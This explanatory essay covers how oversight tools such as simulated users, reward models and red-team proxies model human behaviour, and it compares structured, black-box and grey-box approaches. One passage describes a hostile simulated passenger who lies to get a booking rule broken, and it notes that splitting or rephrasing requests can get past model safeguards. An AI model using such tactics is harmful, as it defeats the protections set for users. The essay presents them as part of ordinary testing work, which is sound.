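# Structured and black-box models of human behavior in AI oversight tools

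## What oversight tools need to predict about people

Oversight tools are software that people use to test, train, monitor or judge AI systems. Many contain a human-response model, which predicts what a person would say, choose, approve or attempt. For example, a company may test a booking assistant with a simulated user, a program that plays a customer, before real customers use it. Developers train chatbots against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Before release, they may also run a red-team proxy, which imitates an attacker and tries to talk the system into something it should refuse. Errors in any of these predictions lead to errors in how the AI system is trained or evaluated.

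The main reason to use a program instead of people is cost. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers of an online shop and expected four tasks to take them 35 to 40 minutes, or nine to ten minutes each. Testing needs many such conversations. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran each of their 115 shop tasks more than 40 times just to find ambiguous instructions. That makes at least 4,600 conversations, which would take people roughly 700 hours at that pace. Their simulated customer cost $0.23 per task.

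A simulated user also starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A person who has already exchanged an office chair through the assistant knows what it will ask, so testing whether it succeeds eight times out of eight on the same request takes eight people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to test a single assistant on 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Few developers could repeat this for every version they build. Zhou and colleagues found large differences between simulators and people but still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments.

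Research on preferences has also substituted language models for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model receives a real participant's demographic details and self-description, then ranks four AI systems in that participant's place. Researchers also use simulation to protect people, who would otherwise have to write and read abuse or talk of self-harm to test how a system handles it. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that simulation may itself do harm by reducing marginalized groups to caricatures.

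### Language models and fine-tuning

Most of these AI systems are large language models, and so are most of the programs that stand in for people. A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. These probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which they run the model over an immense quantity of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

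A base model has learned a good deal but is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

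Fine-tuning is further training of this kind. Developers adjust the existing weights again, using a much smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as good answers to questions. If they have a way to score answers, they can also let the model produce its own and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### A simulated customer

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built at the company Sierra, tests agents: language models that can act through software tools as well as talk. In the retail part the agent can look up and change orders in a shop's database, and it has to follow the shop's written policy. The customer is another language model working from an instruction that the agent never sees.

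One instruction to the simulator describes Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." At every turn the simulator receives this text and the conversation so far, and it produces the customer's next message, which is the human response the tool predicts. *τ²-Bench* (2025) also involves predicting actions, because its simulated user has tools too and can act on the shared environment. *T1-Bench* (2026) restricts its simulated customer more tightly, steering it towards finishing the task efficiently and barring it from requests that the available tools could not resolve.

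τ-bench scores the agent automatically. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state, with the bottle returned and nothing else changed, and if its replies contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The scoring doesn't check whether the simulated customer behaves realistically, so the score is unaffected if a real Mei Davis would have lost patience at the third question or left out her postcode.

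Developers use the prediction to compare agents, and the businesses that deploy those agents rely on it indirectly. When Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases. With some simulators in that role, the same agent's success rate was as high as 77.8%. A business that relied on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures per hundred conversations but get about 36.

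### A reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard method for fine-tuning a model towards answers that people like. Lambert divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask raters to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. They train a reward model on these choices. Third, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent.

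The response that a reward model predicts is therefore a narrow one: which of two answers a rater would pick. The usual form of the prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, a single number that the reward model assigns to an answer given its prompt. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number instead of the next word. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Large positive numbers give probabilities close to 1, large negative numbers close to 0, and zero gives one half.

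Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. A score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

To fit r, developers look for the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training shifts the scores to lower the total penalty.

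The training procedure uses the reward model's predictions on answer after answer with no person watching, so mistakes in them affect how the finished system behaves for everyone who uses it. The reward model may mispredict what raters would choose, or it may predict their choices correctly when the raters themselves are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and that they may reward a confident answer even when it is false. A reward model that reproduces this habit accurately will train a system to sound confident.

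### A stand-in for attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. People can do this by hand, within the limits on time and numbers already described, and a red-team proxy automates some of it. An ordinary simulated customer is badly suited to the job. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that such simulators have a "benevolence bias", which makes them more cooperative than real users, and describes newer "non-collaborative" simulators that model malicious intent, emotional manipulation and insistence.

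Before deploying a booking agent, a developer could test it in the airline setting of τ-bench, where policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The developer uses a hostile simulated passenger as a proxy for a real one and gives it the goal of getting such a ticket changed anyway. The passenger asks, is refused, asks again, lies about having a funeral to attend, then claims that a colleague of the agent has already agreed. The proxy has to predict what a determined person would try next, given what has failed so far.

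The developer uses the outcome to decide whether to release the agent and which defenses to add first. With a booking agent, a wrong prediction loses some money. With general-purpose models, the harm can be far greater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The consequences of error are also uneven, because attackers need only one approach that works. The same report finds that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a proxy presses the same request a thousand times but never splits it, a vulnerable system will look secure. If the proxy is much more skilled than the people it stands for, the developer holds back a usable product or trains it to turn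 away honest customers.

### Why oversight is a hard setting for prediction

Plenty of software predicts what people will do, but oversight adds two difficulties. The first is that the AI systems keep changing, and people change their behavior in response to the system they are dealing with. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) identifies this response as a special problem for engineers. Data on human responses are always data on responses to a particular system. The shoppers in Seshadri and colleagues' study talked to GPT-4o, and those in Zhou and colleagues' study talked to GPT-5.2. Neither set of conversations shows how people react to later agents, which have new abilities and fail in new ways. Reward models have the same problem because raters compared answers from an earlier system, while the reward model must score answers from its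 successor, including some of a kind that no rater has seen.

The other difficulty is optimization pressure. When developers train or select an AI system to score well on a model of human responses, they also push the system towards that model's errors, even if no one intends to. Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The error averages zero for an answer picked at random. But if developers generate a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead over a typical answer is error, because a high score is as likely to come from error as from quality. With a thousand answers, the top answer's error is larger still on average, even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

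Training is a more thorough search than picking the best of a thousand, so Lambert treats the reward as a proxy at best and says developers must keep the system from optimizing it too far. The same problem arises when developers tune an agent against simulated users. Practicing on customers who volunteer every detail doesn't teach an agent to ask good questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may improve in ways that real users do not need. Developers can also train a system against a red-team proxy until every attack in the proxy's repertoire fails. The measured success rate of attacks then falls to zero, even if attacks outside that repertoire still work.

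The two difficulties make each other worse. Optimization moves a system away from the behavior that people have already responded to and toward unfamiliar cases, where the human-response model has the least data. Good average accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence that an oversight tool will work. The model needs to be accurate on behavior that nobody has yet seen, chosen by a search that favors the model's mistakes.

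The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths recall that engineers have asked them for the latest model of human behavior in a convenient format, and that they had to reply that none exists. They want such a model to apply in any situation where an engineer needs a prediction and to predict accurately, but they observe that research has tended to gain generality at the expense of accuracy, or the reverse. An explicit theory, such as that people choose whatever serves their interests best, yields a prediction for any situation, but often a false one. A flexible model fitted to a large record of choices can be very accurate within that record and wrong outside it. The ordinary reward model already combines the two approaches, with one line of explicit theory about how scores become choices and a huge learned function for the scores themselves. Builders of oversight tools therefore have to decide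 whether to write down how they think people behave, learn it from data, or combine the two, and if they combine them, which parts to fix in advance.

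## Structured, black-box and grey-box models

Control engineers faced this choice long before anyone built a simulated customer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In system identification, they build mathematical models of dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs. A dynamic system is one whose future depends on its past, such as an aircraft wing or a customer whose next message depends on the conversation so far.

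### How engineers fit a model

Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, describe four ingredients of system identification: data, a set of candidate models, a method of estimation and a procedure for validation. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, gives the example of an electric heater that warms a tank of water, where the input is the voltage and the output is the temperature. The heater's power drives the temperature, and power rises with the square of the voltage, so a straight-line relation between voltage and temperature will not fit. The engineer therefore squares the voltage first, which settles the structure, meaning the form of the equations, and leaves a few unknown numbers, called parameters.

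Next the engineer runs the heater over the range of voltages it will meet in use and records the temperatures. Estimation then means choosing the parameter values θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ (measured temperature − predicted temperature given θ)²

Fitting a reward model to raters' choices is the same step with a different penalty. Finally, the engineer compares the model's predictions with new measurements. If they don't match, the engineer tries another structure or a better experiment and repeats the process.

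The measurements have to be new because a flexible model can fit the noise in old data. For simple curve-fitting with d parameters and N measurements, Ljung gives the expected squared error on new data as roughly (1 + 2d/N) times the error on the old data. With 1,000 measurements, the error on new data is about 0.4% higher for a model with two parameters and 20% higher for a model with a hundred. The approximation requires d to be much smaller than N, so it doesn't apply to large neural networks. Ljung concludes that engineers should use what they know about a system to narrow the set of candidate models, provided that the set still contains a good approximation of the system.

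### From white to black

Schoukens and Ljung sort models by how much prior knowledge goes into them. A "snow-white" model comes entirely from known laws and constants, so building it involves no system identification. If the engineer knows the equations but has to estimate some constants, the model is "off-white". Squaring the heater's voltage gives a darker, "smoke-grey" model, which rests on rough physical reasoning. Ljung's rule is that this reasoning should use only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. Models at the dark end are general functions that can approximate almost any relation between past measurements and the next output. They include neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. Schoukens and Ljung warn that such models amount to curve-fitting and may miss the system's intrinsic features.

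*Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) describes three models of one car. The physics-based model calculates the forces on the car from established formulas for tires and drivetrain, with 16 unknown parameters. The black-box model replaces these formulas with a neural network that has two hidden layers. The grey-box model adds the results of the other two.

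Engineers don't agree on what counts as a grey-box model. In *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), using any source of information besides the measured data is enough, so squaring the voltage would qualify. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) has a stricter definition, in which some components must come from first principles while others only represent cause and effect. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) uses "deep grey-box" for a theory-based model combined with a deep neural network. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (2025), Boos, Mälzer and colleagues find no clear definition in the literature. They also say that the colors have shifted from describing where a model's knowledge came from to describing how well people can understand the model.

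The terms here have their older sense, which classifies models by the source of their knowledge. A structured model has equations or modules that state how behavior arises, with parts that are meant to correspond to something in the person. A black-box model is a flexible model fitted to inputs and responses, with internal parts that have no meaning assigned in advance. In a grey-box model, theory fixes some parts and data supply the rest. The definitions of structured and grey-box models overlap, since most structured models have constants estimated from data. Such a model still counts as structured if every constant has a stated meaning. A model counts as grey-box if it relies partly on a learned component whose internal parts have no stated meaning.

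### A rater who likes long answers

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. She favors the more correct one, but length also sways her. A structured model of her choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a·Δq + b·Δℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Δq is the quality gap, A's score for correctness minus B's, and Δℓ is the length gap in hundreds of words. The parameters a and b are the weights she gives to a point of quality and to an extra hundred words. If b is 0.5 and two equally correct answers differ by 200 words, she picks the longer one 73% of the time. An expert has to supply the quality scores, because the equation doesn't compute them from the text.

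A black-box model needs no such expert:

P(A preferred to B) = f(text of A, text of B)

The function f is a neural network that takes in both texts, and developers train it on a record of her choices. It may pick up her taste for length, as well as habits that nobody thought to write down, such as a preference for bullet points. It also doesn't have to follow the equation's constraints. In the structured model, if she prefers A to B with probability 73%, B always gets 27%, even when it is shown first. The network could give B 40% when B comes first. That would be a mistake if order doesn't affect her choices, but an improvement if she tends to favor whatever she reads first.

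The grey-box version gives quality to a network and keeps length explicit:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(g(A) − g(B) + b·Δℓ)

The network g turns each text into a score, which replaces both the expert's points and the weight a. A developer can look up b, the weight on length, or set it to zero to predict what the rater would choose if length didn't matter. This prediction is less reliable if g's score also includes the effect of length, which is possible because g can detect length too.

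### Knowing what an agent does and how it does it

The three models differ in what an observer tries to know about an agent. Black-box knowledge is the complete map from situations to the agent's responses, for example which answer a particular rater would choose from every possible pair. White-box knowledge also includes the algorithm that produces the responses, with its modules and their connections. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels for the modules, so the observer knows which one holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects the action.

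The same distinction applies to access. Someone has black-box access to an agent if they can put it in any situation and record what it does, but cannot look inside it. People have a mixture of access to one another, because they see behavior from outside but also have a working theory of what causes it. For example, they guess that a friend who goes quiet before an exam is nervous.

Complete black-box knowledge doesn't determine the algorithm, because many algorithms produce the same responses. Some differ only in steps that do nothing, but more importantly, two sensible accounts may agree on every choice. For example, one rater may enjoy long answers for their own sake, while another cares only about correctness but believes that longer answers are more likely to be correct. The equation above can describe both raters with the same a and b, so more choices of the same kind would not distinguish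 them. A different experiment might distinguish them. If a trusted checker told both raters that the two answers were equally correct, the first would still pick the longer one and the second would have no reason to.

An observer who can see the whole algorithm could still swap the labels "belief" and "preference" between two modules without changing the diagram. Justifying the labels therefore requires something outside the diagram, such as the expectation that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

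### What economists mean by "structural"

The two raters would also react differently to a change in the AI system, a distinction economists describe with the word "structural". Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that economists originally called a relationship structural if it stayed the same under a given class of policy interventions. They could then use it to forecast the effects of any policy in that class, including untried ones. The word now often just means that a model has explicit economic equations and parameters.

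Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how far the two senses can come apart. In one of his examples, sellers see the price of their own goods but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. When inflation is higher than they expected, they partly mistake it for demand for their goods and produce more:

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist with many such years on record would find a reliable link between inflation and output, and might advise the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. But people would come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation would shrink to zero, and output would return to trend. The value of k can change too. In Lucas's model, it falls when the general price level becomes more erratic,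 because sellers then infer less from their own prices. Lucas therefore denied that success in short-term forecasting is evidence that a model can evaluate policies.

In oversight, a new AI system corresponds to the new policy. If a retrained chatbot pads every answer, a rater who took length as a sign of correctness may learn that it isn't, and her b will then fall, while a rater who simply enjoys long answers will keep the same b. The equation is a structured model of both raters, but b is structural in the economists' original sense only for the second, since specifying a mechanism doesn't guarantee that its parameters will stay fixed.

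Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the record of the structural approach in economics mixed at best, with few stable parameters found. His later paper takes a more modest aim from Jacob Marschak, who argued in 1953 that answering many policy questions requires only that certain combinations of parameters stay fixed. If raters get tired and choose more randomly, so that a and b both shrink by a third, a model with the old values would overstate how predictable the raters are. But the ratio a/b would be unchanged, and a developer needs only that ratio to work out how many extra words make up for one point of quality.

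### Properties that people mistake for structure

Structure is most often confused with readability. Boos and colleagues give two examples of models that have one without the other. Engineers derive finite-element models from physical theory. These models divide an object into many small pieces and compute the forces on each, and the results are often too complicated for a person to follow. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is built from data, but anyone can trace its decisions if it is small. The tree may predict a rater's choices using questions that don't correspond to anything she considers.

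Small size is also a poor test of whether a model is structured. Structured models tend to be compact. In *Grey-box state-space identification of nonlinear mechanical vibrations* (2018), the grey-box model has few nonlinear coefficients, each with a physical meaning, while the black-box alternative has many with no direct interpretation. But a three-coefficient curve chosen only because it fits the data is still a black box, and Schoukens and Ljung mention physical models with thousands of equations.

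A structured model can also be inaccurate. If the rater ignores length and rewards politeness, σ(a·Δq + b·Δℓ) is still a structured model of her, but it is wrong. This is misspecification, which Schoukens and Ljung call structural model error. They warn that flaws in a physical model may also corrupt its parameter estimates, so the value of a might be wrong too.

Open weights lead people to confuse white-box access to a simulator with a white-box model of the person it simulates. When a company publishes the weights of the language model behind a simulated customer, outsiders can run every step of the model's calculation and change any number in it. They still don't have a white-box model of a customer, because nobody has identified which of those numbers, if any, correspond to a customer's patience or budget.

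### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer tells a language model to play a customer and "act frustrated". The model is still a black box, because the instruction doesn't specify how frustration arises or what it leads to, and the model's training determines how the word affects its behavior. A program would add structure if it kept a patience score, lowered it each time the agent repeated a question, and ended the chat at zero. That rule makes a definite claim about customers, and someone could check whether it is correct. If a language model wrote the customer's messages while the program applied the rule, the whole simulator would be a grey box.

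The standard reward model, a learned score inside the fixed Bradley-Terry formula, is also a grey box. The formula rules out many patterns of preference. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1, so A and C differ by 2 and the model must predict that raters choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, however much data shows this pattern.

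Theory can also reach further into such a model. Ho and Griffiths describe networks that predict choices between gambles under the constraints of expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is

U = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is what the outcome is worth to the person. The probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to e^U. For two gambles this works out as σ(U_A − U_B), the Bradley-Terry formula again. The difference is that theory now also dictates how the score is put together from outcomes and probabilities, and the network supplies only the function u. Both models are grey, but this one is lighter.

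The hardest case is a network that learns a psychological mechanism without being designed to. Ho and Griffiths report that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks on the behavior of artificial agents with varied goals and perceptual abilities. The networks had no built-in concept of a mind but reproduced several findings about how people understand others, including inferences about goals and, to some extent, false beliefs. However, Nematzadeh and colleagues found that standard networks did not separate appearance from reality, which psychologists regard as essential to understanding a false belief.

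By the definitions above, such a network is a black box, because its builders assigned no meaning to its parts in advance. The label therefore depends on the model's history and doesn't measure its performance. If a network has acquired the mechanism that a theorist would have written down, the two models should predict equally well, even in new situations. They differ in what a developer can know before those situations arise. The theorist's model contains the mechanism by construction, while someone has to find the network's mechanism, show that it controls the output and argue that people have it too.

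### Forward and inverse models

All the models described so far predict a person's response from her situation. Ho and Griffiths call these forward models. An inverse model infers what a person wants or believes from what she did. People make such inferences constantly. For example, someone who sees a colleague walk towards a burger restaurant at noon infers that she wants a burger and thinks the place is open.

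Inverse models usually contain forward ones, so an error in predicting behavior can become an error about the person. Suppose a third of a shop's customers are impatient, and that after the assistant's third question impatient customers quit 40% of the time and patient ones 10%. These two rates are a forward model. Out of 300 customers, 40 impatient and 20 patient ones will quit, so a customer who quits is impatient with probability two thirds. But if the website froze and patient customers quit just as often as impatient ones, the rates are wrong. Quitting is then not evidence of impatience, and the correct probability is still one third.

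A person's purpose also affects how much an algorithm can learn from their behavior. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, people moved across a grid to a goal while avoiding tiles that carried a points penalty. The experimenters also told some of them to show an observer which tiles carried penalties. A learning algorithm estimated the penalties more accurately from these people's paths than from the paths of people who only did the task.

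Simulated users and red-team proxies need forward models that can run unaided, because they must produce the next message or attack. Schoukens and Ljung distinguish prediction, in which a model estimates the next output from the real outputs so far, from simulation, in which it has to continue without the real outputs. A developer who gives a simulated customer half of a real transcript and compares its next message with the real one is testing prediction. When the simulator is used to test an agent, it continues from its own earlier messages, and small departures from human behavior can build up. Schoukens and Ljung caution that a model may predict well and still fail completely at simulation.

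Some modelers want one model to handle both forward and inverse tasks. In physics, *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (2026) describes grey-box modeling as aiming both to forecast a system and to infer its physical parameters. Developers often expect something similar of reward models, though less openly. They use the model to predict a rater's choices, which is a forward task, and then use its score as though it measured what people want. For the rater who likes long answers, the best forward model includes the length term b·Δℓ, because length affects her choices. Whether the training signal should include it depends on whether she values length or mistakes it for correctness, and her choices alone cannot show which is true.

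## Predicting behavior outside the data

Developers can check a human-response model against recorded behavior, but they have to rely on it where no record exists. Extrapolation means predicting behavior in situations unlike those in the data they fitted the model to. Situations can differ from the data in four ways, and a model may predict well under one kind of difference but fail under another.

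In covariate shift, the inputs change but people still respond to them by the same rule. Suppose the rater who likes long answers has only compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and a new chatbot writes answers of 1,000 words. Her taste is the same, but there are no data on how it applies to answers that long.

The rule can also change while the inputs stay the same, for example if the company replaces her with someone who dislikes padding. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) calls this model shift.

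An intervention changes the situation. If a shop adds a refund button to its chat window, customers have an option that nobody had in the old transcripts. They may also start using the chat differently, just as people adjust to a new policy in Lucas's example.

In closed-loop use, which Schoukens and Ljung call simulation, the model continues from its own earlier outputs. A simulated customer can therefore drift away from the data even if the shop, the agent and the real customers never change.

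### The argument for structure

The usual argument for structured models is that they predict better outside their data, which oversight tools have to do. On this argument, a flexible model can fit any pattern in its data, including patterns that hold only there, while a structured model's equations rule out most of those patterns.

Oversight tools are used in new situations because the AI systems they oversee keep changing. Whether a new situation falls outside a model's data depends on what that data covers. A legal question is outside the data of a small network trained on one rater's choices about recipes, but it may not be for a language model whose training text included millions of arguments about law.

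Equations rule out some patterns. The formula σ(a·Δq + b·Δℓ) cannot represent a rater who likes long answers only when they are about cooking, but it also cannot represent one who likes extra length up to a point and dislikes it after that. With the length coefficient b at 0.5 per hundred words, the formula predicts that a rater would pick an answer 2,000 words longer than an equally correct rival 99.995% of the time. A decision tree trained only on gaps of up to 200 words might predict 73%, the rate for the largest gap in its data, which is crude but probably closer to the truth.

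The conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that the form the equations impose also holds in the new situation. General reasoning about models cannot establish this, but economists have tested it on choices between gambles, where they have good theories and a lot of data.

### Lotteries and new groups of people

Andrews and colleagues gathered 44 data sets from 14 papers in experimental economics, each from a different group of people, or subject pool. Participants had valued simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. Each value is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds as good as the lottery.

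The economists compared two structured models with two black boxes. Their version of expected utility theory has one parameter, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Prospect theory has four. Two of them shape the value of gains and losses, and the other two turn each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 1% chance counts as about 6%, so long shots look more attractive than they are. The black-box models were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts a lottery's value mainly from the values of similar lotteries in the data.

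When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models within the same pool, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict another. Raw errors are hard to compare across pools, because people in some pools disagree more about the same lottery, and no model that sees only the lottery can predict those disagreements. The economists therefore used a ratio:

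normalized transfer error = error on the new pool ÷ smallest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself

If a transferred model misses by $5 and the best locally fitted model misses by $2, the normalized error is 2.5. A value of 1 means that the transferred model is as accurate as the best locally fitted one.

The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in favorable cases, so prospect theory's advantage was that it avoided very bad predictions. Andrews and colleagues calculate that each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the error for one more pair of pools, provided the pools resemble random draws from a common population. When they relaxed that condition, the upper ends of the ranges still differed.

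A further test is evidence against the idea that the flexible methods had learned the quirks of one group of people. Thirty of the pools came from a single study of 30 countries, in which 29 groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the other group valued 23 of them. When the economists used only these pools, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. People in different countries did value the lotteries differently, but this reduced every model's accuracy to a similar degree, and the theories had an advantage only when the lotteries changed.

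Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with an invented case. Suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fits this perfectly by predicting $3 for everything. Expected utility theory also fits it, if the value of z dollars is about z^0.58:

½ × 10^0.58 ≈ 3^0.58

If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. If a new lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the tree still predicts $3. The theory predicts just under $11 because it relates the value of any lottery to its prizes and probabilities, and one observation was enough to determine the curve.

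Narrow coverage had a similar effect in the real data. In three of the pools, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these pools, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other training pools. The three pools supplied the training data in 129 of the 1,892 possible transfers, or 7%, so they may be responsible for many of the random forest's worst results. The gap also narrowed when the economists trained on three pools at a time instead of one. A developer who can collect more varied comparisons from raters may therefore get much of the benefit of a theory.

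### When people answer differently

The 30-country result suggests that a model's structure does not protect its predictions when the response rule changes. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding using neural networks and more data. The study used two datasets of choices between pairs of gambles. One came from laboratory experiments in Israel for a 2015 prediction competition and covers 446 participants and 150 problems. The other, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 problems that people were paid to answer online.

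The table gives the error of models that Thomas and colleagues fitted to the laboratory data. Each model predicts the proportion of people who choose one gamble over the other, and the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual proportions, times 100.

| Model | New laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.53 | 2.69 |
| BEAST, a psychological model | 0.98 | 2.47 |
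| Random forest with psychological features | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Neural network plus decision noise | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The network's typical error grew from about 7 percentage points to 16. BEAST, which is built from explicit assumptions about how people estimate and compare payoffs, did hardly better online. The random forest did better than both. It was a black box, but psychologists had chosen some of its inputs, such as the probability that one gamble pays more than the other. Networks trained on the huge online dataset also did worse on the laboratory problems than the small laboratory network did, so the larger dataset didn't produce a general model of choice.

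To find out why, Thomas and colleagues looked at problems where one gamble is better because it offers at least as high a chance as the other of reaching any given payoff. In the laboratory, participants chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time on 95% of these problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. The online participants seemed to choose more randomly.

The researchers therefore kept the laboratory network and added a two-parameter model of noise. In this model, some people guess, and the rest follow the network's prediction after its log-odds are multiplied by a constant below 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. The best fit had 27.6% of people guessing and a constant of 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the log-odds are 2.94. Multiplying by 0.62 gives about 1.8, or 86%. Including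 the guessers, who choose the gamble half the time, lowers the prediction to 76%.

This correction cut the error on the online problems from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half of the gap to a network trained on online data. The researchers needed online choices to estimate its two parameters, so it could not have predicted the change in advance, and it made predictions for the laboratory worse. A company that moves from expert raters to hurried crowd workers faces a similar change. A small sample of the new raters' choices may be enough to re-estimate two parameters, even when it is far too small to retrain a network.

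### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Economists have most often claimed an advantage for structured models in predicting the effects of interventions. The best-known success concerns BART, a rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 1970, planners mostly used gravity models, in which the number of trips between two zones rises with the zones' size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it was very hard to get a useful answer from a gravity model about a new kind of transport.

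McFadden modeled individual commuters instead. In his approach, each way of getting to work has a value V, which depends on attributes such as cost, waiting time and walking distance. The Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options, then gives the probability that a commuter picks option i:

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / Σ e^(Vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the options. The weights on cost and time come from choices among cars and buses. To predict the use of a railway that doesn't exist, the modeler computes its V from its planned fares and timetable and adds it to the sum.

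McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before they could use BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975. The team had forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share was 6.2%.

The other figures were less exact. The team predicted that 55.8% of commuters would drive alone and 14.9% would take the bus, but the real shares were 59.9% and 12.2%. McFadden says the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk to a station. The formula also makes the strong assumption that a new option takes riders from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares, so the ratio of drivers to bus passengers stays fixed. If a railway attracts mainly bus passengers, the formula will predict too many people on buses, as it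 did here.

BART is also only one case, and predictions of rail use have a poor record. *Scaling the Summit*, in Transfers Magazine, describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten American projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. Thirty years after BART opened, a writer in ACCESS Magazine remarked that few later rail forecasts elsewhere had come close, even though McFadden's models had been published. Over-optimistic planners may explain this better than faulty equations do. Still, one accurate total for BART, with errors that partly canceled out, is weak evidence that the model's structure was correct.

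The structured model's main contribution was to describe every option by attributes that a new option would share, such as the cost and duration of a journey. A black box given the same attributes could also make a prediction for a new railway, but the prediction might not be sensible.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

Most black boxes in these comparisons learned from one narrow dataset. Centaur is a test of training on broader data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues created it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into ordinary English. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers trained only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

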